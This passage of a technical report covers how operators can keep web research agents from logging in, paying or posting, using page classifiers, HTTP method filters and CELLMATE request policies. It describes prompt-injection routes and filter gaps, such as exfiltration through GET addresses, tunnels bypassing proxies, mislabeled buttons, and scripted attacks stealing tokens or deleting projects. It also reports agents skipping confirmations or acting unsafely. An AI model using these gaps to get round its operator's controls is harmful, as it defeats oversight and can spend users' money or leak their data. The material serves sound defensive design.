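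Since 15 September, websites that newly join Cloudflare, a company that filters traffic for many websites, have by default allowed search crawlers but blocked AI training bots and agents on pages that show ads. Owners can change these settings. The default protects ad-funded websites, whose business agents harm by reading their pages, and it does not separate reading from acting. Many news articles carry ads, so Cloudflare would block a research agent from the kind of page it most needs to read, while a checkout page without ads would fall outside the rule.

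Websites sometimes block agents by accident. Walmart, a retail partner of Muse, says it did not intend its human-verification checks to stop the assistant. The property site Zillow acknowledges that its defences against scraping sometimes block agents it permits. A read-only agent stops at such checks, so it could miss pages that the site was willing to let it read.

### A file that could express the policy

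A website that wants agents to read but not buy has no standard way to say so. Robots.txt deals in paths, and a product page and its basket button share one. Marro and colleagues propose a second file, `agent-permissions.json`, with rules for individual parts of a page. A site places it at a fixed address, and a single page can link to a different version that overrides it. The file has four top-level fields:

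- `metadata` gives the version of the format, the date of the last update and the author.
- `resource_rules` states what an agent may do with particular elements of a page.
- `action_guidelines` describes wider behaviour in ordinary language, using terms such as MUST and MUST NOT.
- `api` points to interfaces built for software, which agents should prefer to the web page.

The first two are mandatory. A resource rule allows or forbids, sometimes with conditions, the combination of a verb, such as `read_content`, `click_element` or `submit_form`, and a CSS selector, the notation web designers use to pick out elements of a page. In Marro and colleagues' examples, an agent may press the "Post" button at most ten times an hour, needs a person's confirmation before following links, and may never click an element the site has labelled `no-agent`.

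With these pieces, a heat-pump retailer could let agents read everything and use the search box but forbid them from pressing the basket button or submitting the enquiry form. Guidelines cover matters that can't be expressed through a single element. One example guideline requires an agent to add "_bot" to its username when it creates an account, and another forbids direct messages except to site administrators.

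The agent's own software has to apply the rules. Before clicking an element, the program that drives the browser looks it up in the file and cancels the click if a rule forbids it. Marro and colleagues have written a Python library for this and a tool that turns a site owner's plain instructions into a file. The check enforces resource rules on any agent whose developer switches it on. Guidelines are weaker because they reach the model only as text, and a hostile site could use them to plant a prompt injection.

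The website cannot enforce any of this through the file. If a developer ignores the file, the site needs another way to detect and block the agent. Marro and colleagues accept this limit in order to have a format that small sites have the resources to use. They expect agent developers to comply to avoid blocks and CAPTCHAs, as search engines came to comply with robots.txt. Their prototypes show that the format can work, but the arrangement depends on wide adoption. They also concede that the format suits ad-funded sites less well, because even a compliant agent can reduce those sites' revenue.

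An operator with a read-only policy could easily adopt the file if it used the file only to add restrictions. A site's permission to post would not override the operator's policy, because otherwise any website could let the agent do things its operator had blocked.

### Is a logged-out reader safer?

The legal argument for staying logged out is fairly strong within the Ninth Circuit. Under *hiQ*, reading a public page probably does not count as unauthorized access, and under *Bright Data*, a website's terms might not bind a logged-out visitor. The injunction Amazon won in March covered only password-protected areas. But these are American decisions, and some are preliminary or depend on the wording of one company's terms.

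A site's terms can also forbid automated reading outright. Amazon's terms prohibit "data mining, robots, or similar extraction tools", according to The Decoder's *A court battle over Perplexity's Comet agent*. A shopper with an Amazon account has accepted those terms, and Amazon could argue that they apply even when the shopper's agent is logged out. Meta lost a similar argument in *Bright Data*, but the court based that decision on the wording of Meta's own contract.

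Civil-liberties groups want to keep such disputes out of anti-hacking law. In a brief described in the Knight Institute's *Amazon v. Perplexity AI* (2026), the institute and the American Civil Liberties Union warn that Amazon's interpretation of that law would chill journalism and public-interest research. The publishers' group News/Media Alliance (2026) filed a brief supporting Amazon.

Copyright is a separate problem because permission to open a page does not include permission to copy it or publish a substitute for it. Blocking checkout and posting pages does not prevent a copyright claim over what the operator stores or what the agent's answer reproduces. Publishers are developing signals for copying and reuse. Marro and colleagues describe AIPref and TDMRep, two emerging standards that let a site declare whether others may use its content for purposes such as training or summarising.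 They also describe Cloudflare's Pay per Crawl, which responds to recognised crawlers with a demand for payment. A research agent that respects these signals may have to leave out a page that it could lawfully open.

Websites may not always welcome reading more than acting. Engadget reports that Shopify's checkout tools let compatible agents update an order and submit it once the buyer has confirmed, while shoppers handle any required authentication themselves. eBay bans buying agents only if they lack its permission. Amazon runs Buy for Me, an agent that buys from other brands' websites, and says that the agent identifies itself and that brands can opt out. These companies accept purchases by software on terms they control. A shop that does the same might prefer an agent that identifies itself and buys to one that poses as a person and copies its prices.

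Logging out therefore reduces an operator's legal exposure more reliably than it earns goodwill from website owners. To earn goodwill, the operator would also have to give its agent an honest name and obey rules that block it by name. But if Amazon blocked the agent by name, the agent would lose access to every product page, including those that Amazon's general rules leave open to crawlers it has not named.

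## How can software recognise a login, checkout or posting page?

Few websites publish a file that lists what each page is for, so the operator's software usually has to work it out. In August 2025, the web standards body W3C published a draft standard for sites to list, at a fixed address, their pages for creating and managing passkeys, which are login credentials that replace passwords. *State of Passkey Authentication in the Wild* (Bhardwaj and Sastry, 2026) surveyed 100,000 popular sites and found such a list on only 12.

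Methods range from checking the words in a page's address, which takes almost no time or money, to having a language model judge the page, which adds a delay and a charge to each step.

### Words in the address

The simplest check compares an address with a list of words such as "login", "signin", "checkout" and "cart" before the browser opens the page. Bhardwaj and Sastry's crawler used such words to find login pages. Of the pages it found by trying standard paths such as `/login`, 94.2% were real login pages. Matching keywords on the homepage was 89.7% accurate. These figures measure how often a match is right. For an operator who wants to block every login page, it matters more how many have addresses without any of the words, and the figures don't measure that.

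Keywords also match pages that only discuss logging in. Bhardwaj and Sastry had more false matches when they searched sitemaps, the lists of pages that sites publish for search engines. Their crawler skips help and blog sections when it explores a site. A blocking rule can avoid some of these errors by matching a whole segment of the URL path, so that it refuses `/login` but allows `/blog/login-security-tips`.

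The software should also check the redirect chain, the series of addresses through which servers forward the browser before a page appears. A link to a newspaper article may lead to a sign-in page, and a "Continue with Google" button leads to Google's own login pages. Bhardwaj and Sastry recognise these redirects by the address patterns of Google, Apple, Microsoft and GitHub. A short list of patterns works on many sites because they use the same few login providers.

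### Fields and forms

HTML, the code that describes a page's contents, provides better evidence. A password field is the most obvious sign of a login form. Sites can also label fields so that browsers can fill them in automatically, with labels such as `current-password`, `one-time-code` for a code sent to a phone, and `cc-number` for a card number. These labels are the same in every language, but sites don't have to use them.

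A form's code specifies its method, usually GET or POST, and the address that will receive its contents. A large text box in a form that uses POST is often for writing a comment or message. Some sites build their editors from ordinary page elements that the user can type into, so the software has to look for those too.

Many login pages start without a password field. On the accounting company Intuit's site, for example, users enter an email address and see the ways to log in only after they continue. Card fields can also be hard to find, because shops often place them in a frame, which is a payment company's page embedded in the shop's own. Software that examines only the outer page will miss them.

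On many modern sites, the server sends nearly empty HTML, and scripts build the visible page in the browser. The documentation for Formasaurus, an open-source form classifier, warns that "all bets are off" if a page relies heavily on scripts and the classifier has only the HTML source. The software should therefore examine the page after its scripts have run.

### Browser functions and button labels

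Some sites log users in or take payment through functions built into the browser. A script can call `navigator.credentials.get()` to request a passkey, or use `PaymentRequest` to open the browser's payment window. Bhardwaj and Sastry recorded passkey calls by inserting a short script ahead of each page's own code, and they treat such a call as definitive evidence that a site supports passkeys. Twitter's page made the call as soon as it loaded, but other sites make it only after a click, so a check that only loads the page will miss those calls.

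Their crawler, which combined this check with several others, detected 143 of the 163 sites in a public directory of passkey sites. Eight of the 20 it missed offered passkeys only to people who already had an account. A page that makes no passkey call could easily still be a login page, because only about a fifth of the 100 most popular sites supported passkeys. For payment calls, the software should react only when the page tries to open the payment window. A shop may check on a product page whether the browser can make a payment, just to decide whether to display a quick-pay button.

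Button labels are often the best way to tell a harmless button from a harmful one on the same page. But *SSO-Monitor* (2023), which presents a tool for finding "sign in with" buttons, notes that these buttons can have any shape and contain any words in any language. The tool therefore also looks for login providers' logos. Bhardwaj and Sastry found passkey logins behind labels that don't mention passkeys, such as "Use Touch ID" and "More sign-in options".

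A label can also make a button seem more final than it is. For example, a button may appear to complete an unauthorised operation but lead to another confirmation. *MobileGrail* (2026), which concerns safety checks for agents on phones, does not count blocking such a button as an error, because nothing on the screen revealed the extra step. An operator of a research agent can accept these blocks too, since the agent has no reason to press such a button.

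### Trained classifiers

Developers can also train a statistical model on labelled examples to learn how much weight to give each signal. Formasaurus' *How It Works* lists the signals its model uses, including the number of fields of each kind, the form's method, button text and labels, and parts of web addresses.

Such classifiers do well on login and sign-up forms. The one in *Measuring Website Password Creation Policies At Scale* (2023) distinguished sign-up forms from other kinds with 94.7% average accuracy. The crawler that used it did not click anything, so it missed forms that appear only after a click. The security company S4E reports 90.56% accuracy for its login-page classifier.

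A detection algorithm in *A Login Page Transparency and Visual Similarity Based Zero Day Phishing Defense* (2025) recognised all 67 login and sign-up pages in a test and misclassified two of 36 other pages. The sample consisted largely of well-known sites, and it was small enough that a detector missing one login page in 50 would still have about a one-in-four chance of recognising all 67.

Measurements for checkout pages are harder to find. HappyHackingSpace's *dît* (2026), an open-source classifier based on Formasaurus, includes checkout, account settings and CAPTCHA among its 20 page types, but its documentation gives only an overall accuracy. In tests on websites it had not been trained on, it correctly classified 82.9% of 1,369 forms and 53.4% of 754 whole pages. The page test was harder, since it had fewer training examples and 20 types to choose from instead of eight. Some errors,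 such as mistaking a blog for a landing page, would do no harm under a read-only policy. Even so, the result gives little reason to trust a single label for a whole page.

### Why a whole page is often the wrong unit

Many pages serve several purposes. If a newspaper puts a login box at the top of every article, software that blocks any page with a password field will block every article. The software should block only the login box and leave the article readable.

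A pop-up checkout causes the opposite error. The software approves a product page, then the agent presses a button and a payment panel opens over the page. The address stays the same, so a check that runs only when the address changes will miss the panel.

In a single-page application, the browser loads one page, and scripts can then replace its contents throughout the visit, sometimes without changing the address. S4E reports that hand-written rules misclassified about 27% of these applications because their contents appeared late. The software has to repeat its checks whenever new forms or buttons appear.

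Lists of English words don't work on pages in other languages. For example, they won't match a Polish shop's "Kup teraz" ("buy now") button. S4E found that page structure, such as the layout of forms and the density of fields, worked better than keywords across languages. These are a vendor's own figures, but the finding makes sense because a Polish card form needs much the same fields as an English one.

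Classifying individual actions avoids some of these problems. *WebOperator* (2025), which describes a web-exploring agent, treats scrolling and following links as safe but form submissions as destructive, because they can change stored data. Blocking form submissions would let the agent read the newspaper without using its login box. It would also stop the agent from searching the subsidy database, because the search uses a form, so the software still has to distinguish between kinds of form.

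### A classifier for the heat-pump pages

A few rules are enough for a simple classifier. This one examines each page after its scripts have run and repeats the check whenever the contents change:

1. Refuse the page if its final address has a path segment such as `/signin` or `/checkout`.
2. Otherwise, show the page, but disable any form or button with a password field, a card field, a comment box or a label such as "Add to basket".
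3. Allow ordinary links, and allow forms that use GET and have a single search field.
4. Disable every other form and button.

The details of the six pages below are invented for illustration.

| Page | What the classifier finds | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer's specifications | Links and a newsletter form | Show the page, disable the form (rule 4) |
| Forum thread | A comment box and a "Post reply" button | Show the thread, disable the reply (rule 2) |
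| Retailer's product page | An "Add to basket" button | Show the page, disable the button (rule 2) |
| Government subsidy database | A POST form asking for postcode and income, with a "Check" button | Show the page, disable the form (rule 4) |
| Newspaper article | A redirect to `/signin` | Refuse (rule 1) |
| Retailer's checkout | `/checkout` in the address and a card field | Refuse (rule 1) |

The classifier allows no page here that it should block, but none of its rules distinguishes the subsidy lookup from an application form. It therefore blocks the lookup, and the agent has to report that it could not look up the household's subsidy.

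Rule 4 is necessary because rules 1 and 2 could fail to block the other pages after small changes. The newspaper might cover its article with a box that asks for an email address and has a "Continue" button, without redirecting the browser. The retailer might open its checkout in a pop-up with the card field inside a payment company's frame, or translate its basket button into German as "In den Warenkorb". Rule 4 would still disable the controls in all three cases.

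Rule 3 leaves a gap because a site can build a basket button as an ordinary link. Operators can reduce this risk by also checking the requests the browser sends.

### WebGuard

A language model can use the meaning of a page as well as its structure, so it might recognise that the subsidy form is only a search. The most detailed test of this ability comes from Zheng, Liao and colleagues (2025), in *WebGuard*, a collection of 4,939 labelled actions from 193 websites in 22 subject areas. Trained annotators spent up to an hour on each site, looking for actions that would change something. They carried out an action only when they could not judge its risk otherwise, and three reviewers then checked the data. Each action has one of three labels:

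- SAFE actions have trivial effects that the user can undo at once, such as following a link, using a search bar or typing a review without submitting it.
- LOW actions have minor, reversible consequences for the user alone, such as logging out, changing a language preference or adding an item to a cart.
- HIGH actions have significant or irreversible consequences and may affect other people. Examples include posting a review, booking a test drive, sending an email and deleting an account.

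The finished collection contains about 1,100 HIGH, 2,300 LOW and 1,600 SAFE actions. A model receives a screenshot of the page or a text description of its elements, along with a proposed action and the label definitions. It predicts the action's label before the action takes place.

Zheng and colleagues first tested models without training them on the data. They report that even frontier models, including GPT-4o, o3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, achieved less than 60% accuracy and caught less than 60% of HIGH actions. Accuracy is slightly higher in the detailed results, where GPT-4o reached 69.2% on one test set and o3 68.1%. Extended thinking usually made Claude 3.7 Sonnet more accurate overall, but the model also tended to miss more HIGH actions.

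They then trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a small open model, on 1,982 of the actions. Its overall accuracy rose from 37% to 80%, and its recall on HIGH actions (the share it labelled correctly) rose from 20% to 76%. They used four test sets to measure how well the training carried over to unfamiliar cases.

| Test set | What was new to the trained model | Actions | Accuracy, before and after training | HIGH recall, before and after training |
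|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long-tail | 15 rarely visited websites | 143 | 26.6% → 84.6% | 14.0% → 86.0% |
| Cross-domain | All social and entertainment sites | 1,669 | 38.3% → 75.2% | 22.3% → 66.8% |
| Cross-website | 35 websites in familiar subject areas | 650 | 42.8% → 87.8% | 21.1% → 90.2% |
| Cross-action | Other actions, mostly on familiar websites | 495 | 39.0% → 86.7% | 20.2% → 83.2% |

The trained model did worst on social and entertainment sites, where it missed a third of the HIGH actions. That is a concern for a policy that blocks posting, because people post most on social sites. An operator who trains a classifier should therefore train it on the kinds of site its agents will visit.

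Some of the errors would not affect a research agent. The model labelled a "Checkout" button HIGH, although pressing it only opened the next page, and it overrated a tick-box partway through a passport application, but a read-only policy would block both actions anyway. The policy would also block many LOW actions, such as adding an item to a cart, so it may still block a HIGH action that the model labels LOW. The 76% figure counts that error as a miss, so it understates how well the model would work under this policy.

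In another respect, the test was easier than real use because Zheng and colleagues did not include deliberate attacks. A hostile site could label a purchase button "Search", or an attacker could post a comment telling the model that a posting form only displays results. An operator can limit the risk from planted comments by giving the model the form's structure without any text written by visitors.

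### Results from later models

Newer models do better on a related test, though not consistently. *OSGuard* (Mohammadmirzaei and Flanigan, 2026) tested how well models could classify 324 proposed desktop actions as allowed, unrelated to the task or unsafe. Without special training, Gemini 3 Pro Preview was right 79.9% of the time, GPT 5.1 63.3% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 60.2%. Gemini made no errors on actions from ordinary tasks, but its accuracy fell to 50% when the researchers changed the computer's files or settings so that an apparently sensible step could do damage.

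The same study found that a good score on one test may not carry over to another. DeAction, an existing safety check running on Claude Sonnet 4.5, had a reported accuracy of 84% on the test its developers built, but only 58% on OSGuard. Recognising dangerous actions also did little to prevent them in complete tasks. When Mohammadmirzaei and Flanigan added Gemini as a check on an agent performing 45 risky tasks, the share the agent completed unsafely fell only from 37.8% to 33.3%.

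Recognition is probably easier under a read-only policy than the OSGuard results suggest. Judging whether deleting a file is safe depends on what the user wanted and which files matter, while recognising a comment form depends only on what the form does.

Operators could instead rely on the agent itself to recognise these pages. In OpenAI's own tests, its Operator agent asked for confirmation in every financial transaction and in 94% of all cases that called for it, up from 92% before it moved to a newer model in 2025. It still failed to ask in about one in 17 cases.

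*SEAM* (2026) tested a more direct question. It restored agents to the point just before they confirmed an action, then let one copy of each agent continue as usual and asked another whether to submit or stop. The question reduced harmful confirmations by only 5 to 12 percentage points, though it had little effect on harmless tasks. The reduction was 17 to 27 points when the warning information appeared on the page the agent was about to confirm. Agents often failed to connect that page with something they had read on an earlier screen. A page-type check mostly avoids this problem because it rarely depends on earlier screens, but the operator should still run it separately from the agent.

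### Why uncertain cases should be refused

Even a fairly accurate classifier becomes unreliable over a long task. If a model catches 76% of risky actions and its errors are independent, it has about a 6% chance (0.76^10) of catching all of ten such actions, and on average it would miss two or three. Based on its results on individual test sets, that chance is about 36% on unfamiliar websites in familiar subject areas and 2% on social and entertainment sites. To have a 90% chance of catching all ten, the model would need to catch about 99% of risky actions.

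The errors are unlikely to be fully independent. If an agent encounters the same basket button ten times, the classifier will probably make the same decision each time. The chance of catching all ten is then closer to 76%, but if the classifier misses the button once, it may miss it every time. Many research tasks will also involve fewer than ten risky actions, or none.

Most classifiers can give a probability as well as a label, so an operator can make one stricter without retraining it. Refusing every doubtful case reduces false allows but increases false denies. The right balance depends on how much worse an unwanted action is than a missed page. Let *p* be the probability that a step would log in, pay, submit or post, *A* the harm if it does, and *R* the loss from refusing a harmless read. The expected harm of allowing the step is *p* × *A*, and the expected loss from refusing it is (1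 − *p*) × *R*. Allowing it makes sense only if

*p* < *R* / (*A* + *R*).

If an unwanted purchase is 50 times as bad as a missed page, the operator should allow a step only when the probability that it makes a purchase is below 1 in 51, or about 2%. The operator should therefore block a form even if a classifier estimates a 90% chance that it is harmless.

An example in Formasaurus' documentation shows how this works. The classifier gives one form a 99.6% probability of being a search form, so the policy can allow it. It gives another form an 86% probability of being for registration and 12% for login. The policy can refuse that form without determining which it is, because both types are identity forms and their combined probability is about 99%. Uncertainty about a form's type affects the decision only when one of the possible types is read-only, such as search.

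The calculation depends on accurate probabilities. If one in ten forms that a classifier rates as 98% safe is actually a purchase form, the 2% threshold offers much less protection than it appears to. Operators should therefore compare the classifier's predictions with actual outcomes on the kinds of site their agents visit.

Tests of a classifier also need to measure false denies. As Hu, Cristea and colleagues (2026) point out in *Beyond Plausible Prediction*, a system that always blocks would score well on false allows but have little practical use. They tested models that had to choose between carrying out a web action, asking for clarification and blocking it. One model, WebSynthesis-Qwen3-8B, wrongly allowed only 0.08% of the unsafe actions and correctly blocked 99.9% of the prohibited ones, but it never asked for clarification when it should have.

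Displaying uncertain pages with their controls disabled reduces the harm of strict blocking, because a mistaken block then often prevents only a click, and the agent can still read the page. The agent loses the most when the information is behind the control, as in the subsidy database.

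## Can web requests be sorted into reads and writes?

Software that watches an agent's traffic can check each request before it leaves, so it doesn't have to predict what a button will do by inspecting the page. Every web request carries a method, and the HTTP standard classes some methods as read-only. An operator could therefore allow only those methods, without a classifier or training data. However, websites don't always use the methods as the standard intends.

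### What makes a method safe

RFC 9110, the current HTTP standard, defines a method as safe if its meaning is "essentially read-only" (section 9.2.1). A client that sends a safe request neither asks for nor expects any change on the server. MDN's *HTTP request methods* classifies the main methods as follows.

| Method | Usual purpose | Safe? |
|---|---|---|
| GET | Fetch a page or file | Yes |
| HEAD | Fetch information about a page without its contents | Yes |
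| OPTIONS | Ask what the server accepts at an address | Yes |
| TRACE | Test the route to the server | Yes |
| POST | Submit data | No |
| PUT | Create or replace something | No |
| PATCH | Change part of something | No |
| DELETE | Delete something | No |
| CONNECT | Open a tunnel through an intermediary | No |

Web developers also call some methods idempotent, which means sending a request several times has the same intended effect as sending it once. The two properties are easy to confuse. DELETE is idempotent because deleting a file twice has the same effect as deleting it once, so a policy that allowed idempotent methods would let an agent delete things.

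The definition of safety covers only what the client requests, so the server can do more. MDN's *Safe (HTTP Methods)* notes that a server may still log a GET request or count it in its statistics. The protocol does not prevent a server from deleting an account when it receives a GET request. Safety is a convention that developers are supposed to follow, and browsers rely on it when they fetch pages in advance to save time.

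### Method filters in Codex

OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, has a filter of this kind. When Codex runs on OpenAI's servers, it has no internet access by default while it works. According to OpenAI's *Agent internet access*, a user who turns on access can restrict it to chosen domains and, separately, to GET, HEAD and OPTIONS requests. Codex then blocks all other methods, including POST, PUT, PATCH and DELETE.

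OpenAI's documentation gives an example of an attack that this option would stop. A user asks Codex to fix a reported bug, and the bug report contains a command that sends the user's latest commit message to an outside server. The filter would block this command because it uses POST, but an attacker could put the same text in the address of a GET request instead.

Codex can also run on the user's own computer, where a proxy can check its requests before relaying them to the internet. OpenAI's *codex-network-proxy* (2026) describes a "limited" mode, intended for read-only access, that allows the same three methods. When the proxy blocks a request, it returns an error with a reason such as `blocked-by-method-policy`. An agent can use the reason to tell a blocked request from a broken website and report the gap correctly.

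OpenAI needed several attempts to make the mode work on ordinary websites, because nearly all of them use HTTPS, which encrypts the whole request, including its method and path. To reach such a site through a proxy, a program sends a CONNECT request that names the host, and the proxy opens a tunnel to it. The proxy then relays data it cannot read, so it can detect that the agent has contacted a shop, but not whether the agent has looked up a price or placed an order.

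The first version, from 23 January 2026, let these tunnels through, so the filter applied only to unencrypted traffic. Four days later, OpenAI changed limited mode to block the tunnels because they would bypass the filter, but this also cut the agent off from most of the web. On 24 February, OpenAI added an option to decrypt the traffic.

With this option on, the proxy issues its own certificate in the website's name and presents it to the agent's software, which has to trust the proxy as an issuer of certificates. The proxy decrypts the request, checks the method and sends permitted requests to the real site over a second encrypted connection. It does this because, according to a comment in the code of *zerobox-network-proxy 0.3.0*, a repackaged copy of the proxy, a proxy that only relays traffic cannot read the requests inside a tunnel once the tunnel is open.

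An operator has to turn all this on, because by default the proxy runs in "full" mode and decrypts nothing. The April 2026 documentation also contradicts itself. According to one passage, limited mode blocks HTTPS unless decryption is on, but according to a later one, the method filter does not apply to HTTPS at all. The later passage matches the January version and may be left over from it, but an operator should send a test POST to an HTTPS site before relying on the filter. The user guides for local Codex, OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* and *Permissions*, list settings for domains but none for methods, so most users may not know that limited mode exists.

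A proxy that decrypts traffic can read any passwords and private messages that pass through it. This matters little for an agent in a fresh browser with no accounts, but much more for one that shares a person's everyday browser.

### Microsoft Entra's filters for agents

Companies may want to restrict agents without restricting the employees who use the same computers. Microsoft is previewing two filters that could help, according to *Configure Web Content Filtering* on Entra Diff, which tracks changes to Microsoft's documentation. The filters are part of the web filtering service in Entra, Microsoft's product for managing access to company systems. One blocks or allows particular HTTP methods, and the other applies a rule only to traffic from AI agents or only to other traffic. Microsoft's example blocks agents from social networking sites that employees can still open. If administrators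 can put both conditions in one rule, they could block POST requests from agents while still letting employees submit forms.

The service can recognise an agent's traffic only with information from Microsoft's client software on the computer, so the filter does not work for office networks that connect without that client.

In July 2026, Microsoft also replaced the four documented traffic types (agents, browsers, applications and unknown traffic) with two, agent and non-agent. An agent that the client fails to recognise would presumably count as non-agent, so rules written for agents would not apply to it. On a computer that runs only a research agent, an administrator could avoid this problem by applying the method filter to all traffic.

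### GET requests that change something

A method filter wrongly allows a request when a website uses GET for an action. Some unsubscribe links in emails, and some links that confirm a new account or an email address, take effect as soon as a browser opens them. Opening such a link sends a GET request, just as opening an article does, so the filter allows both.

The best-known case came in 2005, when Google released Web Accelerator, which sped up browsing by fetching linked pages before the user clicked on them. Some web applications used ordinary links for their delete buttons, so the program deleted users' data when it fetched those links. It relied on GET requests being safe, as the standard permits, but those applications did not follow that convention.

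A research agent could make the same mistake, and an attacker could encourage it by planting a link in a page. The damage depends largely on what the agent has access to. A delete link usually works only in a logged-in session, so opening it does nothing if the agent has no cookies. Confirmation and unsubscribe links often contain a code that identifies the recipient, so they work in any browser. An agent that reads the user's email could easily open one.

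The filter can also miss logins. If a user is already signed in to Google and has approved a site before, a "Continue with Google" button may log them in to that site through a series of redirects that are all GET requests. This is another reason to start the agent in a browser without cookies.

### POST requests that only read

The opposite error, a false deny, is probably more common in research. Developers often use POST for searches because GET puts the whole search into the address. *The HTTP QUERY Method* (Reschke, Snell and Bishop, 2026) lists three drawbacks of doing that: addresses have length limits that nobody can be sure of in advance, some data is awkward to encode in them, and servers are more likely to log an address than the contents of a request. A developer might, for example, prefer to keep a search that contains a postcode and an income out of the address.

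An outsider cannot tell from the method whether a POST request is a search or a submission. Reschke and colleagues note that recognising a search takes specific knowledge of the server and address involved.

GraphQL, a language that lets a page's scripts request exactly the data they need, makes sorting harder still. Sites commonly send all GraphQL requests by POST to a single address, so a request for a price and a request to place an order may differ only in their contents. The extra rules in a later version of OpenAI's Codex proxy would not help, because they can match a decrypted request's method, path, query and headers, but not yet its contents.

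Even Google's search crawlers, which visit pages to index them, send POST requests as well as GET. http.dev's *HTTP Methods* cites figures from Google's search relations team showing that HEAD, OPTIONS, PUT, PATCH and DELETE together make up under 1.5% of the crawlers' requests. Scripts on the pages trigger these requests, and blocking OPTIONS or PATCH can stop some pages from displaying properly. A strict method filter could therefore leave an agent with an incomplete page.

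An agent restricted to GET can still open most pages that it finds through a search engine. Google indexes only addresses that respond to GET, so a site that wants its content to appear in search results has to make it available that way. The agent is more likely to lose material that search engines don't index either, such as the results of the government subsidy lookup.

### The QUERY method

HTTP now has a method for this kind of lookup, called QUERY. It carries its search terms in the body of the request, as POST does, but the standard defines it as safe, like GET. The Internet Engineering Task Force, which maintains HTTP, published the standard in June 2026 as RFC 10008. InfoQ's *IETF Publishes RFC 10008, Adding the QUERY Method for Safe Requests* (2026) describes QUERY as the first new standard method since PATCH in 2010.

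If the subsidy database used the HTTP QUERY method for lookups, a method filter could allow them and still block a grant application sent by POST. The household's postcode would also stay out of the URL, although the database would still receive it.

Adoption of QUERY may take years. It is a Proposed Standard, the first stage of the formal standards process, and no website has to use it. Existing filters would also need updating. Codex's option allows only GET, HEAD and OPTIONS, so it would block QUERY along with POST, a typical drawback of default-deny.

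Adding QUERY to the list is reasonable, but like GET, it is read-only just by convention, so a careless or hostile developer could still make a QUERY request place an order.

### A request log from one product page

These errors can occur together, as in the invented log below. The heat-pump agent opens a retailer's product page, looks for reviews that mention noise, and then orders a pump that nobody asked for. The log leaves out the dozens of requests for images, fonts and advertisements that a real page would add. The filter allows GET, HEAD and OPTIONS.

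| Request | What it does | Filter | Correct under the policy? |
|---|---|---|---|
| `GET /heat-pumps/model-x` | Loads the product page | Allow | Yes |
| `GET /images/model-x.jpg` | Loads a photograph | Allow | Yes |
| `POST /graphql` | Fetches the current price and stock | Block | No: false deny |
| `POST /events` | Records how far the visitor scrolled | Block | Yes |
| `POST /reviews/search` | Finds reviews that mention noise | Block | No: false deny |
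| `GET /cart/add?item=4417` | Adds the pump to the basket | Allow | No: false allow |
| `POST /cart` | Changes the quantity to two | Block | Yes |
| `POST /checkout/place-order` | Places the order | Block | Yes |

The filter handles five of the eight requests correctly, including the one that would spend money. Blocking the price request harms the answer most, because the page still loads without the price and the agent might conclude that the retailer doesn't publish one. The software should therefore tell the agent when it has blocked a request that the page made on its own.

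The basket request gets through because this retailer uses a link for the button. The page classifier would have disabled the button because of its "Add to basket" label, so using both checks would block the request. If the label were in German, both checks would miss it.

No change to the list of methods would fix all three errors. Allowing POST would restore the price and the reviews, but it would also let the agent place the order. The software needs information about what each address on this site is for.

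### How CELLMATE gives requests a meaning

CELLMATE, a research system by Meng and colleagues, supplies that knowledge through an "agent sitemap", which names and describes each request that matters for security. In their partial sitemap for Amazon, a GET request for the cart page is `ViewCart`, a POST request to the cart is `UpdateCart`, and a POST request to the final checkout URL is `PlaceOrder`. An entry can also match the contents of a request, which could distinguish a GraphQL price query from a GraphQL order.

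The system works in five steps:

1. A site's developers, or a third party that users trust, write the sitemap. They also write a set of policies, each of which allows an action, denies it or allows it under a condition. One Amazon policy permits `PlaceOrder` only if the total is below a set amount.
2. The user describes a task. A language model works out which sites the task needs and then picks the smallest set of policies that would let the agent complete it. The model sees only the task and the policies, so text planted on a web page cannot influence its choice.
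3. The user reviews the selected policies in a dialog box and can change them. After that, the permissions stay fixed until the user updates them.
4. CELLMATE turns the policies into a lookup table of requests and decisions.
5. A Chrome extension intercepts every HTTP request from the agent's browser session, looks it up and allows it, blocks it or checks its condition.

Because the extension works inside the browser, it doesn't need a proxy to decrypt traffic. Meng and colleagues acknowledge that another extension could interfere with theirs, so a network proxy or a modified browser would be harder to get around. They chose an extension because it is easy to install and gives a detailed view of what the browser is doing.

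Checking requests also removes the need to anticipate every way an agent might reach a page. Meng and colleagues found that restricting only an agent's navigation tool is not enough, because the agent can reach the same pages with its other tools.

Much of CELLMATE's complexity comes from conditions on purchases. To enforce a spending limit, for example, the extension must save the total from the checkout page, because the page disappears before the browser sends the order. It also needs a counter, since an agent limited to $50 could otherwise place two orders of $49. A research agent needs none of this, because its policy blocks `PlaceOrder` regardless of the total.

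The second step does not suit research either. CELLMATE grants no permissions unless the task names its websites. Meng and colleagues give "purchase a coffee maker" as a request it would reject for this reason. A household that asks which heat pump is cheapest names no site, and finding the right sites is part of the agent's job. An operator could instead apply one fixed policy everywhere, allowing every action the sitemap identifies as a read. This would also remove the risk of the model picking the wrong policies.

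### What the tests of CELLMATE measured

That risk was small in the tests. Meng and colleagues adapted 209 tasks for shopping, travel and code-hosting sites from an existing benchmark, and two researchers labelled the policies each task required. Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 each chose exactly the right set of policies in more than 94% of tasks in every category. Each model made between two and eight errors across all the tasks.

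The accuracy figure combines harmless errors, such as leaving out a permission that the task needed, with errors that gave the agent more permissions than it needed. The researchers also rewrote the tasks to be clear and to name their sites, so vaguer requests from real users would probably produce more errors.

Meng and colleagues tested CELLMATE's security with WASP, a benchmark of prompt-injection attacks on browser agents. When they reran its attacks, fewer than 17% succeeded against OpenAI's o1 and fewer than 7% against the other models. Because such weak attacks are a poor test of a defence, the researchers assumed that the attacker already controlled the agent completely, and wrote a script for each of the benchmark's 12 attacks on GitLab. These included stealing access tokens, deleting projects and adding the attacker's login key. The user's task was only to comment on an issue or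 upvote it, and CELLMATE, with permissions limited to that task, blocked all 12 attacks.

This test is good evidence that the enforcement works even if the model has been fooled, which can't be shown by testing only how well a model resists attacks. It doesn't show how many attacks CELLMATE would stop in general, because it covered one website, the researchers wrote the sitemap themselves, and every attack required an action that the policy prohibited. The policy allowed comments, so an attacker could still have made the agent post a malicious one. A read-only policy prevents this by blocking all comments.

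CELLMATE slowed browsing only slightly. Without it, 11 page visits on GitLab took an average of 13.93 seconds over 30 trials. CELLMATE increased that time by 7.25% with 100 sitemap entries and 15% with 300. Both increases add less than a fifth of a second per page, far less than an agent usually spends waiting for its language model.

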